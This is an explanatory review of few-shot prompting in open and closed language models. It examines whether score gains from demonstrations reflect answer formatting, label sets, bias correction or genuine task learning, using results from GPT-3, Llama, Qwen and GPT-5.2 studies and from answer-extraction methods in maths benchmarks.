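# Few-shot gains in open and closed language models: surface calibration or new capability

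## Few-shot prompting and the ways it can raise a score

A large language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text produces an answer. Few-shot prompting puts a handful of solved examples, called demonstrations, before the question. Scores often rise as a result. The demonstrations may have shown the model what an answer should look like, or they may have taught it something, and comparing scores with and without them is rarely enough to tell which.

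Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, use a prompt short enough to print whole. The task is to decide whether a film review is favourable. With no demonstrations ("zero-shot") the prompt comes down to this:

```
Input: Amazing.
Sentiment:
```

With two ("two-shot") it becomes:

```
Input: Subpar acting.
Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film.
Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing.
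Sentiment:
```

The model performs the same operation on both prompts: it computes probabilities for whatever follows the last colon. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change, so the demonstrations have no effect on later prompts that omit them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made this vocabulary standard. Its few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 demonstrations; today the term usually means 1 to 32. "In-context learning" covers any change in the answers caused by material in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. The term does not imply that the model learns a new task from the prompt, since a footnote in the same paper deliberately leaves open whether it does that or recognises a task from its training.

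### Two ways to score an answer

One way to score the film prompt is to read off the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" and take the larger, whatever else the model might have written. When an answer runs to several tokens, the evaluator adds up logarithms:

log p(answer | prompt) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

Extra tokens can only lower this sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so evaluators commonly divide it by the number of tokens. Brown and colleagues did that for most multiple-choice tasks. On three datasets they instead divided the answer's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:". This already corrects for answer bias, because it removes the advantage of an answer that the model favours whatever the question.

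The other way is answer extraction, in which the model writes a response and a program searches it for the answer. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that some earlier evaluations looked for the label only at the start of the response, so a correct label later in the text received no credit. An extraction program may also accept "non-entailment" but miss "no-entailment". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), evaluators usually compare probabilities for models that have only been pretrained and match text for models with further training, and an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.

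The choice matters a lot for few-shot gains. When the evaluator compares probabilities, an unreadable answer cannot occur, and neither can an answer outside the allowed set, so demonstrations get little credit for preventing them. (Some credit may remain. If the model's likeliest continuation is some third thing, the probabilities of the two labels are leftovers, and the comparison between them can be noisy.)

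With closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a company's service, evaluators often have no choice, because the service returns text and no probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, scores open models (those with downloadable weights) by probabilities and closed ones by generated text for exactly this reason. Access varies by company and by release:

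- OpenAI's GPT-4o returned probabilities for the 20 likeliest tokens, which was enough for multiple-choice letters in *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on fables. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must now drop the request unless they set reasoning effort to "none", and GPT-6 Astra has no such setting. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol as rejecting "none" too, so unless the rule has changed they return no answer probabilities either.
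- Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists requests for probabilities as ignored and the matching field in the reply as always empty.
- Google went the other way for a time. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced probabilities for Gemini models on its cloud platform. A user of Google's developer forum, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, later reported getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

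For models that would not return probabilities, *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) estimates them from ten sampled answers. These estimates are coarse, since an answer with a true probability of 5% will be missing from about 60% of samples of ten. Asking the model in words which continuation is most likely measures something different. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) treats the probabilities as ground truth and checks the verbal replies against them.

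### Five things a demonstration can supply

First, the two-shot film prompt shows an answer format, one word straight after the colon. GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, show how much format alone can raise a score. Brown and colleagues note that nothing indicates to an ordinary language model that the passage ends there, so it gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot. When they recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions and put several solved ones in the prompt, it scored 86.4%. With only one solved question it scored 72.5%, worse than with none, perhaps because models need several examples to pick up the pattern. The template changed along with the number of examples, so the ten-point gain is not purely an effect of demonstrations, but it is hard to see it as new knowledge of English.

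The prompt also shows which answers the task allows (the label set). Without this information, a model could reasonably write "Neutral" or "Enthusiastic" after "Sentiment:", and either answer would score zero.

Demonstrations can also correct answer bias, the tendency to favour some answers whatever the input. Zhao and colleagues found that, under one particular prompt, GPT-3 consistently gave reviews too high a probability of being "Positive". With the usual cut-off of 50%, it labelled many unfavourable reviews "Positive". Moving the cut-off to 68% would have brought accuracy to 94%, so the probabilities already separated most favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Demonstrations can also make bias worse, since GPT-3 leaned towards whichever label appeared most often or last in the prompt. To correct the bias, Zhao and colleagues propose contextual calibration, which rescales the probabilities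 by those the model gives to an empty input.

Then there is task recognition. The two solved reviews identify the job as sentiment classification, which the model has met many times in training, and the model applies what it already has. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define this by what the model ignores. Under pure task recognition the inputs and the labels matter, but not which label goes with which input:

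p(answer | new input, input–label pairs) = p(answer | new input, inputs, labels)

If the labels in the film prompt are swapped, so that "Subpar acting" is labeled "Positive" and "Beautiful film" is labeled "Negative", a model that relies only on task recognition will still answer "Positive" to "Amazing."

Task learning means picking up from the pairs a link that the model did not already have. Suppose whoever swapped the labels meant something by it: a review is "Positive" if it mentions the acting and "Negative" if it does not. Knowing about sentiment is no help with that rule. The model has to get it from the pairs, and then the right answer to "Amazing." is "Negative". (Two pairs are too few to pin the rule down, since plain reversed sentiment fits them equally well.)

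Format, label set and bias correction make up surface calibration, which does not include task learning. They raise the score without changing discrimination, the ability to tell which allowed answer fits a given input.

Task recognition falls between surface calibration and new capability, and how to classify it is disputed. The case for calling it surface calibration is that the examples teach the model nothing new, and a single sentence such as "classify the sentiment of this review" might work as well. But a model that has not recognised the task is answering the wrong question, so recognising it makes the answers more accurate as well as better formatted.

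Part of the dispute is over the definitions of recognition and learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, define recognition as identifying the label set, which makes it surface calibration almost by definition. They count choosing the right label as task learning, even on ordinary sentiment data, where the model had surely learned the link between text and label before the prompt. So a correct "Positive" for "Amazing." can count as recognition under Pan and colleagues' definition and as learning under Yang and colleagues' definition.

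The line between task recognition and task learning is also unclear. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes a line of theory in which demonstrations serve as evidence about a hidden task. On this view, if the model already holds enough hidden tasks, nearly everything counts as recognition. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that appears to learn a new mapping may be matching it to concepts from pretraining, which could be called an advanced form of task recognition. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) adds a step between recognition and learning, in which the model combines known relations, as when a robot has to follow a familiar colour rule and a familiar order rule at once.

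### One rise, several causes

Suppose a model labels 100 film reviews, half favourable and half unfavourable, and adding two demonstrations to the prompt raises its score from 50% to 74%. At least three explanations are possible.

| What the demonstrations did | Without demonstrations | With two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Made answers readable | 68 readable answers, 50 of them right; 32 unreadable, though 24 of those point to the right label | 100 readable answers, 74 right |
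| Corrected a bias | "Positive" every time, so 50 right | 37 favourable and 37 unfavourable reviews right |
| Improved judgment | 100 readable answers at chance level, 50 right | 100 readable answers, 74 right |

The same increase in score can arise in two ways. The demonstrations may only make the model's answers easier to read, in which case its verdict on every review is unchanged and a person reading the raw text carefully would have scored it at 74% both times. Or they may improve the verdicts themselves, which were random guesses in the zero-shot setting.

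The bias account is hard to test from the answers alone. The zero-shot probabilities may already have ranked the reviews well enough for a better cut-off to get 74 right, in which case discrimination did not change. But 37 answers go from wrong to right and 13 from right to wrong, all of them readable, and in the text this looks very much like a change of judgment. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can check whether a better cut-off explains the gain, but with many closed models nobody outside the company can do this.

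In machine learning, "calibration" can also mean confidence calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model gives every answer 95% confidence and gets 74% of them right, it is overconfident by 21 points. Lowering every stated confidence to 74% fixes this without changing any answer or the score. Zhao and colleagues draw the same distinction and compare their own kind of calibration to zeroing a scale before use.

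### A test for new capability

The five sources suggest testing whether demonstrations still help once everything except the link between inputs and answers is supplied by other means. The tester writes an instruction that names the task, lists the allowed answers and fixes the format. The tester then accepts any clear answer when scoring and corrects the answer bias before comparing prompts with and without demonstrations. Any remaining gain is a candidate for new capability, but task recognition does not count, because the instruction already names the task.

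Long and colleagues ran the instruction part of this test on four instruction-tuned models. In three of them, a sentence listing the allowed labels raised accuracy about as much as five demonstrations did, and adding demonstrations to that sentence raised accuracy little further.

The instruction must not state outright the rule being tested, such as the acting rule in the film example. If it does and the gain disappears, we can't tell whether the model could have learned the rule from examples.

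The zero-shot baseline also has to be fair. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow the idea of "task demands" from child psychology, where a child who has an ability may still fail a test of it by misunderstanding the question. They tested the same ability in open models in more and less demanding ways. They compared writing an answer with choosing between fixed ones, and replying to a question about language with having the model's probabilities read directly. The more demanding method in each pair gave lower scores, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. So a zero-shot failure by a small model is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, and small models are where a few-shot gain is easiest to mistake for a new capability.

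A score from one prompt is also not enough to establish a capability. Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the same four demonstrations could move a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's score on film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) addresses this problem by defining a capability as average performance, over many questions and prompts, that stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly notes that a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or from the program that reads the answer.

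*The Master Key Hypothesis* also separates latent capabilities, which prompting can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. By that definition, no few-shot gain could be a new capability, because a prompt produced it. This conclusion seems too hasty, since a model that infers a made-up rule from sixteen examples can do something with them that it could not do without them, even if it could already infer rules in general. The same question arises in research on fine-tuning, which does change the weights, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) calls it teaching versus elicitation.

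### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

How much demonstrations can add depends heavily on a model's training. A base model is trained only to continue text, so it may respond to the bare zero-shot film prompt with a label, a sentence or another review. Demonstrations can therefore correct a lot. An instruction-tuned model is also trained to follow requests, so a plain sentence can often establish the format and label set. A reasoning model is trained to work through problems at length, and OpenAI says its own reasoning models generate hidden reasoning tokens before replying. For such a model, the probability of "Positive" directly after the prompt is a poor guide to the answer it would give after reasoning.

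Whether a model is open or closed does not determine whether it is instruction-tuned or whether it returns probabilities. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, a closed model, in versions without instruction tuning so that they could compare it fairly with the open base models LLaMA and OPT. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model with downloadable weights, but *MORABLES* lists it among the models that would not return probabilities.

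Whether a model's weights are public does not itself change its answers, but open and closed models tend to differ in size, training and scoring method, which can affect few-shot gains. If an open base model gains 20 points from demonstrations and a closed instruction-tuned model gains 2, instruction tuning could account for the whole difference, and so could scoring one model by its probabilities and the other by its generated text.

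## Zero-shot and few-shot scores compared across model families

The simplest evidence about few-shot gains is a pair of scores for the same model on the same test, one without demonstrations and one with them. Researchers have published many such pairs since 2020. The size of the gain varies across them, and in some the demonstrations lower the score.

### GPT-3 and the effect of size

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of similar design, from 125 million parameters up to the 175 billion of GPT-3, and tested each with and without demonstrations. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with size than zero-shot scores did. They suggested that larger models may be better at learning from a prompt, though they also warned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark. (Their procedure favoured the few-shot side a little. Where a dataset had spare questions, they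 tried several numbers of demonstrations on those and kept the best, a choice that zero-shot prompting does not offer.)

The gap can also widen for a duller reason. These are the percentages of correct answers on two of the tests, for five of the eight models:

| Parameters | LAMBADA, no demonstrations | LAMBADA, 15 demonstrations | WebQuestions, no demonstrations | WebQuestions, 64 demonstrations |
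|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7 | 22.0 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6 | 57.0 | 4.6 | 19.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1 | 78.1 | 7.9 | 24.8 |
| 13 billion | 72.5 | 81.3 | 8.2 | 33.5 |
| 175 billion | 76.2 | 86.4 | 14.4 | 41.5 |

WebQuestions tests whether a model can recall facts from memory. The few-shot gain grows from 4 points in the smallest model to 27 in the largest, but at all eight sizes the few-shot score is roughly three to four times the zero-shot score. The 64 solved questions in the prompt do not contain the answers to the rest of the test, so the models must already have had most of these facts, and the demonstrations helped them produce answers that the marking would accept. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unfamiliar to GPT-3. Correcting for that unfamiliarity adds more points for a model that has more facts stored,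 so the gap would grow with size even if every model used the demonstrations equally well.

LAMBADA, the last-word test, has a different pattern. Brown and colleagues say its demonstrations show the model that exactly one word is wanted. Below 2.7 billion parameters, demonstrations lowered the score in three models out of four. From 2.7 billion upwards, they raised it by 9 to 11 points, with no clear trend. So models had to reach a certain size to pick up even this simple convention from examples. The ability to use the prompt does improve with size, but here the models mostly use it to learn the answer format.

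Training data overlap is another concern for the LAMBADA scores. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which introduced the T0 model, cites Brown and colleagues' own estimate that 57% of the test passages were in GPT-3's training data. Brown and colleagues found that the overlap made a negligible difference. Any effect would tend to raise both zero-shot and few-shot scores, so the overlap casts more doubt on the scores themselves than on the gain between them.

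Translation is the clearest case of demonstrations bringing out an ability the model already had. From Romanian into English, GPT-3 scored 19.9 on BLEU (a measure of word overlap with a human translation) with only an instruction. One solved example raised the score to 38.6, and the full set raised it only to 39.5. One pair of sentences is too little to learn Romanian from, and Brown and colleagues say that the ability to translate must come from pretraining.

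Demonstrations raised scores most on tasks where the model had to write its answer. They helped less on tasks scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed options, adding 0.4 points on HellaSwag and 4.5 on StoryCloze, which both test choosing the right ending, and 7.5 on Winogrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to.

### Five models sort the news

GPT-3 was a base model, while most models in use today are instruction-tuned. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, tested five newer instruction-tuned models: two closed (Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini) and three open (Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout). Each model had to sort the same 200 articles from AG News, a standard news dataset, into World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. The prompt listed the four categories and asked for only the category name.

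The score is macro-F1. For each category, it combines precision (the share of articles the model put there that belong there) with recall (the share of articles belonging there that the model found), then averages the results across the four categories. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | 0 shots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
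| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The largest score changes are too big to be explained by sampling error. Llama 3.1 8B gains 34 points with two demonstrations but loses nearly all of that gain with eight. Llama 3.3 70B has the best zero-shot score of the five models but loses 27 points with two demonstrations. The two closed models' best few-shot scores are 4 and 5 points higher than their zero-shot scores, and neither gain is statistically significant. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming gains this small would take at least 700 articles.

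They explain the 8B model's curve by format. They say the model could classify the articles all along, but without an example it either did not give a single label or wrote something that no program could read. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the shape of the curve. They report how often the answer-reading program failed for the 70B model and the two closed models (it never failed for the closed models), but they give no figure for the 8B model, so readers cannot check whether its zero-shot answers were unreadable or simply wrong.

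Some outside evidence supports them. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, also gave AG News articles to Llama 3.1 8B, which reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 without demonstrations. Like Dwivedi and Soni, they listed the labels in the prompt, but they asked for the form "Answer: <label>" and allowed 512 tokens instead of 20. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples of articles, but it suggests that a different prompt and a higher token limit can recover most of the 34 points without examples.

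The collapse at eight demonstrations is harder to explain. Dwivedi and Soni propose that the longer prompt overwhelmed the model's context capacity. But an AG News article averages about 37 words, so eight of them total roughly 300 words, a very short prompt for a current model.

### The 70B model's dip

Dwivedi and Soni argue that format did not cause the dip in Llama 3.3 70B's scores. Their first program for reading answers failed on up to 76% of this model's responses. They replaced it with one that failed on at most 2%, and the scores in the table come from this second program. Because the dip remained, they conclude that the model really did misclassify more articles. They suggest that one to three examples lead the model to reason about the examples, while a larger number moves it back towards giving short labels.

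The printed details do not fit this explanation well. The example of a typical failure is a sentence that describes the article and ends with "World" in bold. The first program, as printed, searches for each label anywhere in the response and ignores capitals, so it would have found "World" and accepted it. But the response would probably have stopped before the label, which comes after more than 20 tokens.

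A bigger problem is that the reported failure rates don't fit the code as printed. The second program accepts only one kind of answer that the first rejects, a variant spelling of "Science/Technology". With five demonstrations, the failure rate fell from 76% under the first program to 2% under the second, so about 148 of the 200 responses would have to be such variants. Only 51 of the articles belong in that category, and a model that put 148 there could not have scored close to 0.785. Either the code that ran was different from the code in the paper, or something else caused the failures.

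This matters for the dip because the second program takes the first label word it finds. If a response began by mentioning "the world's largest software maker" and the token limit then cut it off, the program would record "World" and count no failure. A failure rate of zero therefore does not show that every recorded label was the model's actual answer.

Answer bias is another possible explanation. One to three demonstrations cannot show all four labels, and Dwivedi and Soni ordered the demonstrations by category, so the last two of eight have the same label. A model biased towards the labels it has just seen would misclassify articles from the other categories. This fits the 70B model's partial recovery with five and eight demonstrations, which can include all four labels. Other results fit less well, since two demonstrations hurt this model more than one did, and Llama 4 Scout did worse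 with eight than with two. Counting how often each model gave each label at each number of demonstrations would help test this explanation. Dwivedi and Soni's category scores are averages over all six settings, so any such bias would be hard to see in them.

### Four demonstrations for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B

Guo and colleagues mainly compare ways of making models reason before they answer, but they also added four demonstrations to the prompts of two models, OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's open Qwen3-8B. They tried this with a direct prompt and with one that tells the model to think step by step. The changes in macro-F1, in points on a scale of 100, were:

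| Task | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, step by step | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | +0.7 | +1.4 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Question types (TREC) | +0.8 | +1.1 | −3.5 | +10.0 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +2.2 |
| Irony (SemEval-2018) | +0.8 | +3.2 | +16.6 | +12.1 |
| Sarcasm (iSarcasmEval) | +1.0 | +2.9 | +10.3 | +10.1 |

The paper's discussion often gives gains as relative percentages, which look much larger than the point gains in the table. For example, the "+37.79%" for Qwen3-8B on irony is a gain of 16.6 points, from 44.0 to 60.7.

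On AG News, demonstrations and step-by-step reasoning have a similar effect on Qwen3-8B's score. The direct prompt scored 78.3 without demonstrations, 83.9 with a request for reasoning, 86.0 with demonstrations, and 85.0 with both. Adding one sentence to ask for reasoning produced most of the few-shot gain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the four examples taught the model what the news categories mean.

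On TREC, where the model sorts questions by the type of answer they need, adding four examples to the direct prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 3.5 points. Guo and colleagues suspect that the model relied too heavily on those particular examples. Answer bias could also play a part, since four examples cannot cover TREC's six categories. But the same number of examples raised the step-by-step score by 10 points. The drop in accuracy on the direct prompt was about 15 questions out of 500, so chance may account for much of it.

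A weaker bias toward answering "sarcastic" is enough to explain the few-shot gain on sarcasm detection, although the demonstrations may also have improved the model's ability to recognize sarcasm. Without demonstrations, Qwen3-8B classified 32.1% of the tweets correctly on the direct prompt, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The official test set has 1,400 tweets, of which 200 are sarcastic. If the model had caught all 200 and had also called 951 of the other 1,200 sarcastic, its accuracy would be 32.1% and its macro-F1 would be 32.0, and both match what Guo and colleagues report. The model was therefore very probably answering "sarcastic" for most tweets. Four demonstrations raised its accuracy to 43.9%, which is consistent with a milder form of the same bias and is still well below the 86% it would get by always answering "not sarcastic".

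### Court decisions, Ukrainian news and fruit names

Several other comparisons from 2026 include larger or newer models, though few have larger samples. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, Ovcharov (2026) tested seven models, including Amazon's closed Nova Pro and the open Qwen3 235B, on 273 Ukrainian court decisions. Adding three demonstrations to the prompt lowered 12 of the 21 scores (seven models on three tasks). Four of those drops were half a point or less. The largest was 26 points, when Qwen3 235B fell from 93.8% to 67.8% at naming the outcome of a case.

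The demonstrations came mainly from the rarer outcomes, while 84% of the cases had the outcome "granted", so answer bias was an obvious possible cause of the 26-point fall. Ovcharov tested this by switching to five demonstrations in roughly natural proportions, four "granted" and one "denied". Qwen3 235B scored 67.4%, no better than before. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the bias account, in which the model copies the proportions it sees. Other versions remain possible because the new demonstrations still left out two of the four outcomes. But those two make up only about 10% of the cases, so getting all of them wrong could not produce a 26-point fall.

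Ovcharov seems wrong to conclude that the harm is intrinsic to demonstrations in Ukrainian and to propose that the language's many word endings interfere. The best evidence against this is his own second study, *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), which tested 12 open models on 204 Ukrainian news items. Demonstrations in Ukrainian raised accuracy by an average of 24 points in the ten models that gave usable answers. The court study also reports two very different scores for Qwen3 235B without explaining why. The model scored 67.8% in the main experiment, but 49.1% with the original Ukrainian wording when Ovcharov compared few-shot prompts on the same number of cases. With a 19-point difference between two parts of one study, the exact score does not mean much.

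The second study also had a legal task, predicting the outcome of a case from its facts, where the average gain was only 3.4 points. The news examples were whole, but Ovcharov had to cut each legal demonstration to 300 characters, from a typical length of 5,000 or more, to fit the smaller models. The cuts may have removed the facts that decided the case, which could explain part of the difference in gains between news and law.

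Llama 3.3 70B appears in all of these experiments, which makes it possible to check whether its dip on AG News is a property of the model:

- On AG News it lost 27 points of macro-F1 with two demonstrations and 12 with five.
- On Ukrainian news it lost 2.5 points of accuracy, a net change of five items.
- At predicting court outcomes from the facts it lost 1 point.
- At naming the outcome from the full text of a decision it lost 8.8 points.
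- At naming the type of case it gained 1.5.

The model's failure to benefit from most demonstrations looks like a pattern, but the collapse does not. Dwivedi and Soni sort their models into four "regimes" and use this one as an example of a strong model that demonstrations disrupt. The results above suggest that such a label depends on the prompt, task and scoring program as well as the model.

More recent closed models can still gain a lot from demonstrations when the prompt leaves out something the task requires. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on completing patterns over a graph whose nodes are named after fruit. The system prompt listed the allowed answers and required exactly one of them, with no explanation. With 300 test items at each setting, accuracy rose substantially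 as the number of demonstrations went from 0 to 32, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80%. The models had the label set and the format from the start, so these can explain little of the gain. The demonstrations supplied the rule for choosing among the answers, which the prompt had left out. The paper also used a comparison with shuffled sequences to rule out the possibility that the models were merely eliminating wrong options.

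### Comparing open with closed models

Other comparisons do not support the pattern in Dwivedi and Soni's table, where closed models look steady and open ones erratic. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) tested how well models read images from materials science. With 16 demonstrations, the closed GPT-4o rose from 52.2% to 73.5% on one set of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, also closed, was inconsistent and sometimes got worse as examples were added, and the open Qwen2.5-VL-32B dropped notably. *Absurd World* (2026), which tested reasoning about everyday situations with altered rules, found that demonstrations lowered accuracy for nearly every model. The closed Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 0.89 to 0.67 on one set of rules. The open reasoning model DeepSeek R1 fell from a perfect score to between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the rules, and the open Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to perfect.

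Instruction tuning explains more of the difference in few-shot gains than openness does. *FewMMBench* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models that take both images and text. The tuned models gained little from four or eight demonstrations and sometimes lost a little, while some base models gained more than ten points. The tuned models it names all have downloadable weights, so this difference appears among open models.

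Model size also complicates the comparison, because companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, so nobody can match an open model to them by size. Few-shot gains grew with the number of parameters in the GPT-3 family, but shrank with it in the later Qwen3 family on Ukrainian news. Ovcharov tested three sizes of Qwen3 there, all with the same chat format and with reasoning switched off, and the gains were 37 points for the 8B model, 35 for the 14B and 15 for the 32B. Their few-shot scores were nearly the same (73.0%, 75.0% and 72.5%). The largest model's main advantage over the smallest was a higher zero-shot score, and demonstrations erased it.

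Headroom, the distance between the zero-shot score and a perfect one, partly explains this. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.5 points of accuracy on film reviews in Guo and colleagues' direct condition, but it had only 5.5 points to gain, so the demonstrations removed about 27% of its errors. Qwen3-8B gained nearly 12 points on sarcasm, which removed about 17% of its errors. Which model benefited more therefore depends on whether one measures points gained or the share of errors removed. Headroom is not a complete explanation, since Llama 3.3 70B started at 58% on Ukrainian news and still gained nothing.

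Base and chat models also receive demonstrations in different formats. A base model receives them as plain text to continue, while a chat model receives them inside a user's message or as earlier exchanges, with hidden markers that show who is speaking. "Category:" at the end of a prompt is a blank for a base model to fill in, but a chat model could reasonably reply to it with a full sentence. Closed services also have their own settings. In the fruit-name experiment, the researchers set reasoning to "none" or "low" and capped responses at 16 tokens. Ovcharov had to leave out DeepSeek R1 14B, an open reasoning model, because its answers were invalid. Many few-shot comparisons therefore leave out reasoning models or test them with reduced reasoning, which is not how people normally use them.

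Even with these confounds, a pair of scores can sometimes rule out an explanation. On the Ukrainian news items, Mistral 7B scored 6.9% without demonstrations and 54.4% with them. There were seven categories, so guessing evenly among them would have scored about 14%. Something besides poor judgment must have lowered the first score, most likely answers that the scoring program could not read. An evaluator cannot work out from the two percentages how much of the remaining gain came from better judgment. That would require counting the unreadable answers, measuring how often the model chose each label, and checking which individual answers changed.

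## Worked examples in mathematics and how answers are extracted

A response to a mathematics problem can run to several paragraphs, and the scoring program has to find one number in it. Two groups of researchers compared few-shot and zero-shot scores while varying how the program extracts that number. Much of the few-shot gain depended on the extraction method, though a few models still gained under corrected scoring.

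### Showing the working

A chain-of-thought demonstration is a solved example that includes the working as well as the answer. A common one asks how many trees workers planted in a grove that had 15 trees before and 21 afterwards. The solution subtracts 15 from 21 and ends with the answer, 6. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as examples of how to arrive at an answer, whereas earlier few-shot prompts gave examples of the answers themselves. Writing the working first helps because the model continues from the text it has already written, so it can build on its own intermediate results.

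The phrase "Let's think step by step" can also make a model write out its working without any examples. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that worked examples still gave higher accuracy in the study that introduced the phrase, on the arithmetic benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The examples may have taught something extra, such as a method for solving the problem, but they also show the model how to end its response, and the scoring program may depend on that.

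Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school test problems, which typically take three or four steps. MATH has 5,000 test problems from high-school competitions.

### How a correct solution can score zero

Suppose a model solves the tree problem and writes: "21 − 15 = 6, so they planted \boxed{6} trees, and the grove now has 21." (The "boxed" command draws a frame around a number in typeset mathematics, and many prompts ask for it.) Three common extraction rules give three different results:

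| Rule | Answer it extracts | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last number | 21 | Wrong |
| Take the number in the box | 6 | Right |
| Take the number after four hash signs, as in GSM8K's own solutions | None | Wrong |

*MATH-Beyond* (2025), a benchmark of problems that open base models fail to solve, lists more failures of this kind. Some programs require the prefix "Answer:" and reject a correct boxed answer without it. Others read only the last box, so they mark a response that boxes 42 and later 84 as wrong even if 42 is correct. *MATH-Beyond* treats this as the program's mistake, which is debatable, since accepting any correct box would let a model answer twice.

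The best extraction rule can also differ between models. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used one program to read MATH answers from Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-3B and a different one for the rest, because a single program misread some answers.

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) tried several extraction rules in turn on GSM8K, taking the last number if the others failed, which left under 0.1% of responses unreadable. But almost any response to a word problem contains a number, so this low rate shows only that the program found one. The AG News program that took the first category word could report no failures for a similar reason. On MATH, most extraction failures came from responses with no boxed answer.

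### Correcting the last-number rule

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned open models, including Qwen2.5 from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 from 1 billion to 70 billion. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and box its final answer. They found that on GSM8K, two open-source evaluation toolkits, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, instead took the last number in the response as the answer. In one case the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the toolkit recorded 12.

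Worked examples hid the problem with extracting the last number as the answer. Each example ended with its answer, so a model that copied the pattern also stopped there, and the last number was the model's answer. Without examples, a model could box its answer and then mention other numbers.

When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the box, zero-shot scores on GSM8K rose above all the few-shot scores. This comparison favoured zero-shot prompting, because they had corrected only the zero-shot scores. They then corrected the few-shot scores too and compared zero-shot prompting with eight examples, picked at random or by methods that favour similar, varied or complex problems. For most models on both datasets, the few-shot scores were about equal to the zero-shot scores or lower. When they varied the number of examples, a few settings beat zero-shot prompting on GSM8K, but only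 by about 0.2 points, or two or three questions.

They also ran a set of tests, still using the old last-number rule, in which they blanked out the examples' questions, then the solutions as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage, and with everything blank it returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level. Examples with only the closing phrase left still helped, which is the most telling result because that phrase contains no mathematics. The drop after blanking the solutions is more ambiguous, because a full solution shows both how to calculate and where to stop.

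In another set of tests, they damaged the example solutions given to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters by replacing half the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. Accuracy hardly changed in most settings. They conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples, and cite maps showing that one model's attention (the weight it gives to each earlier token) puts little weight on the examples.

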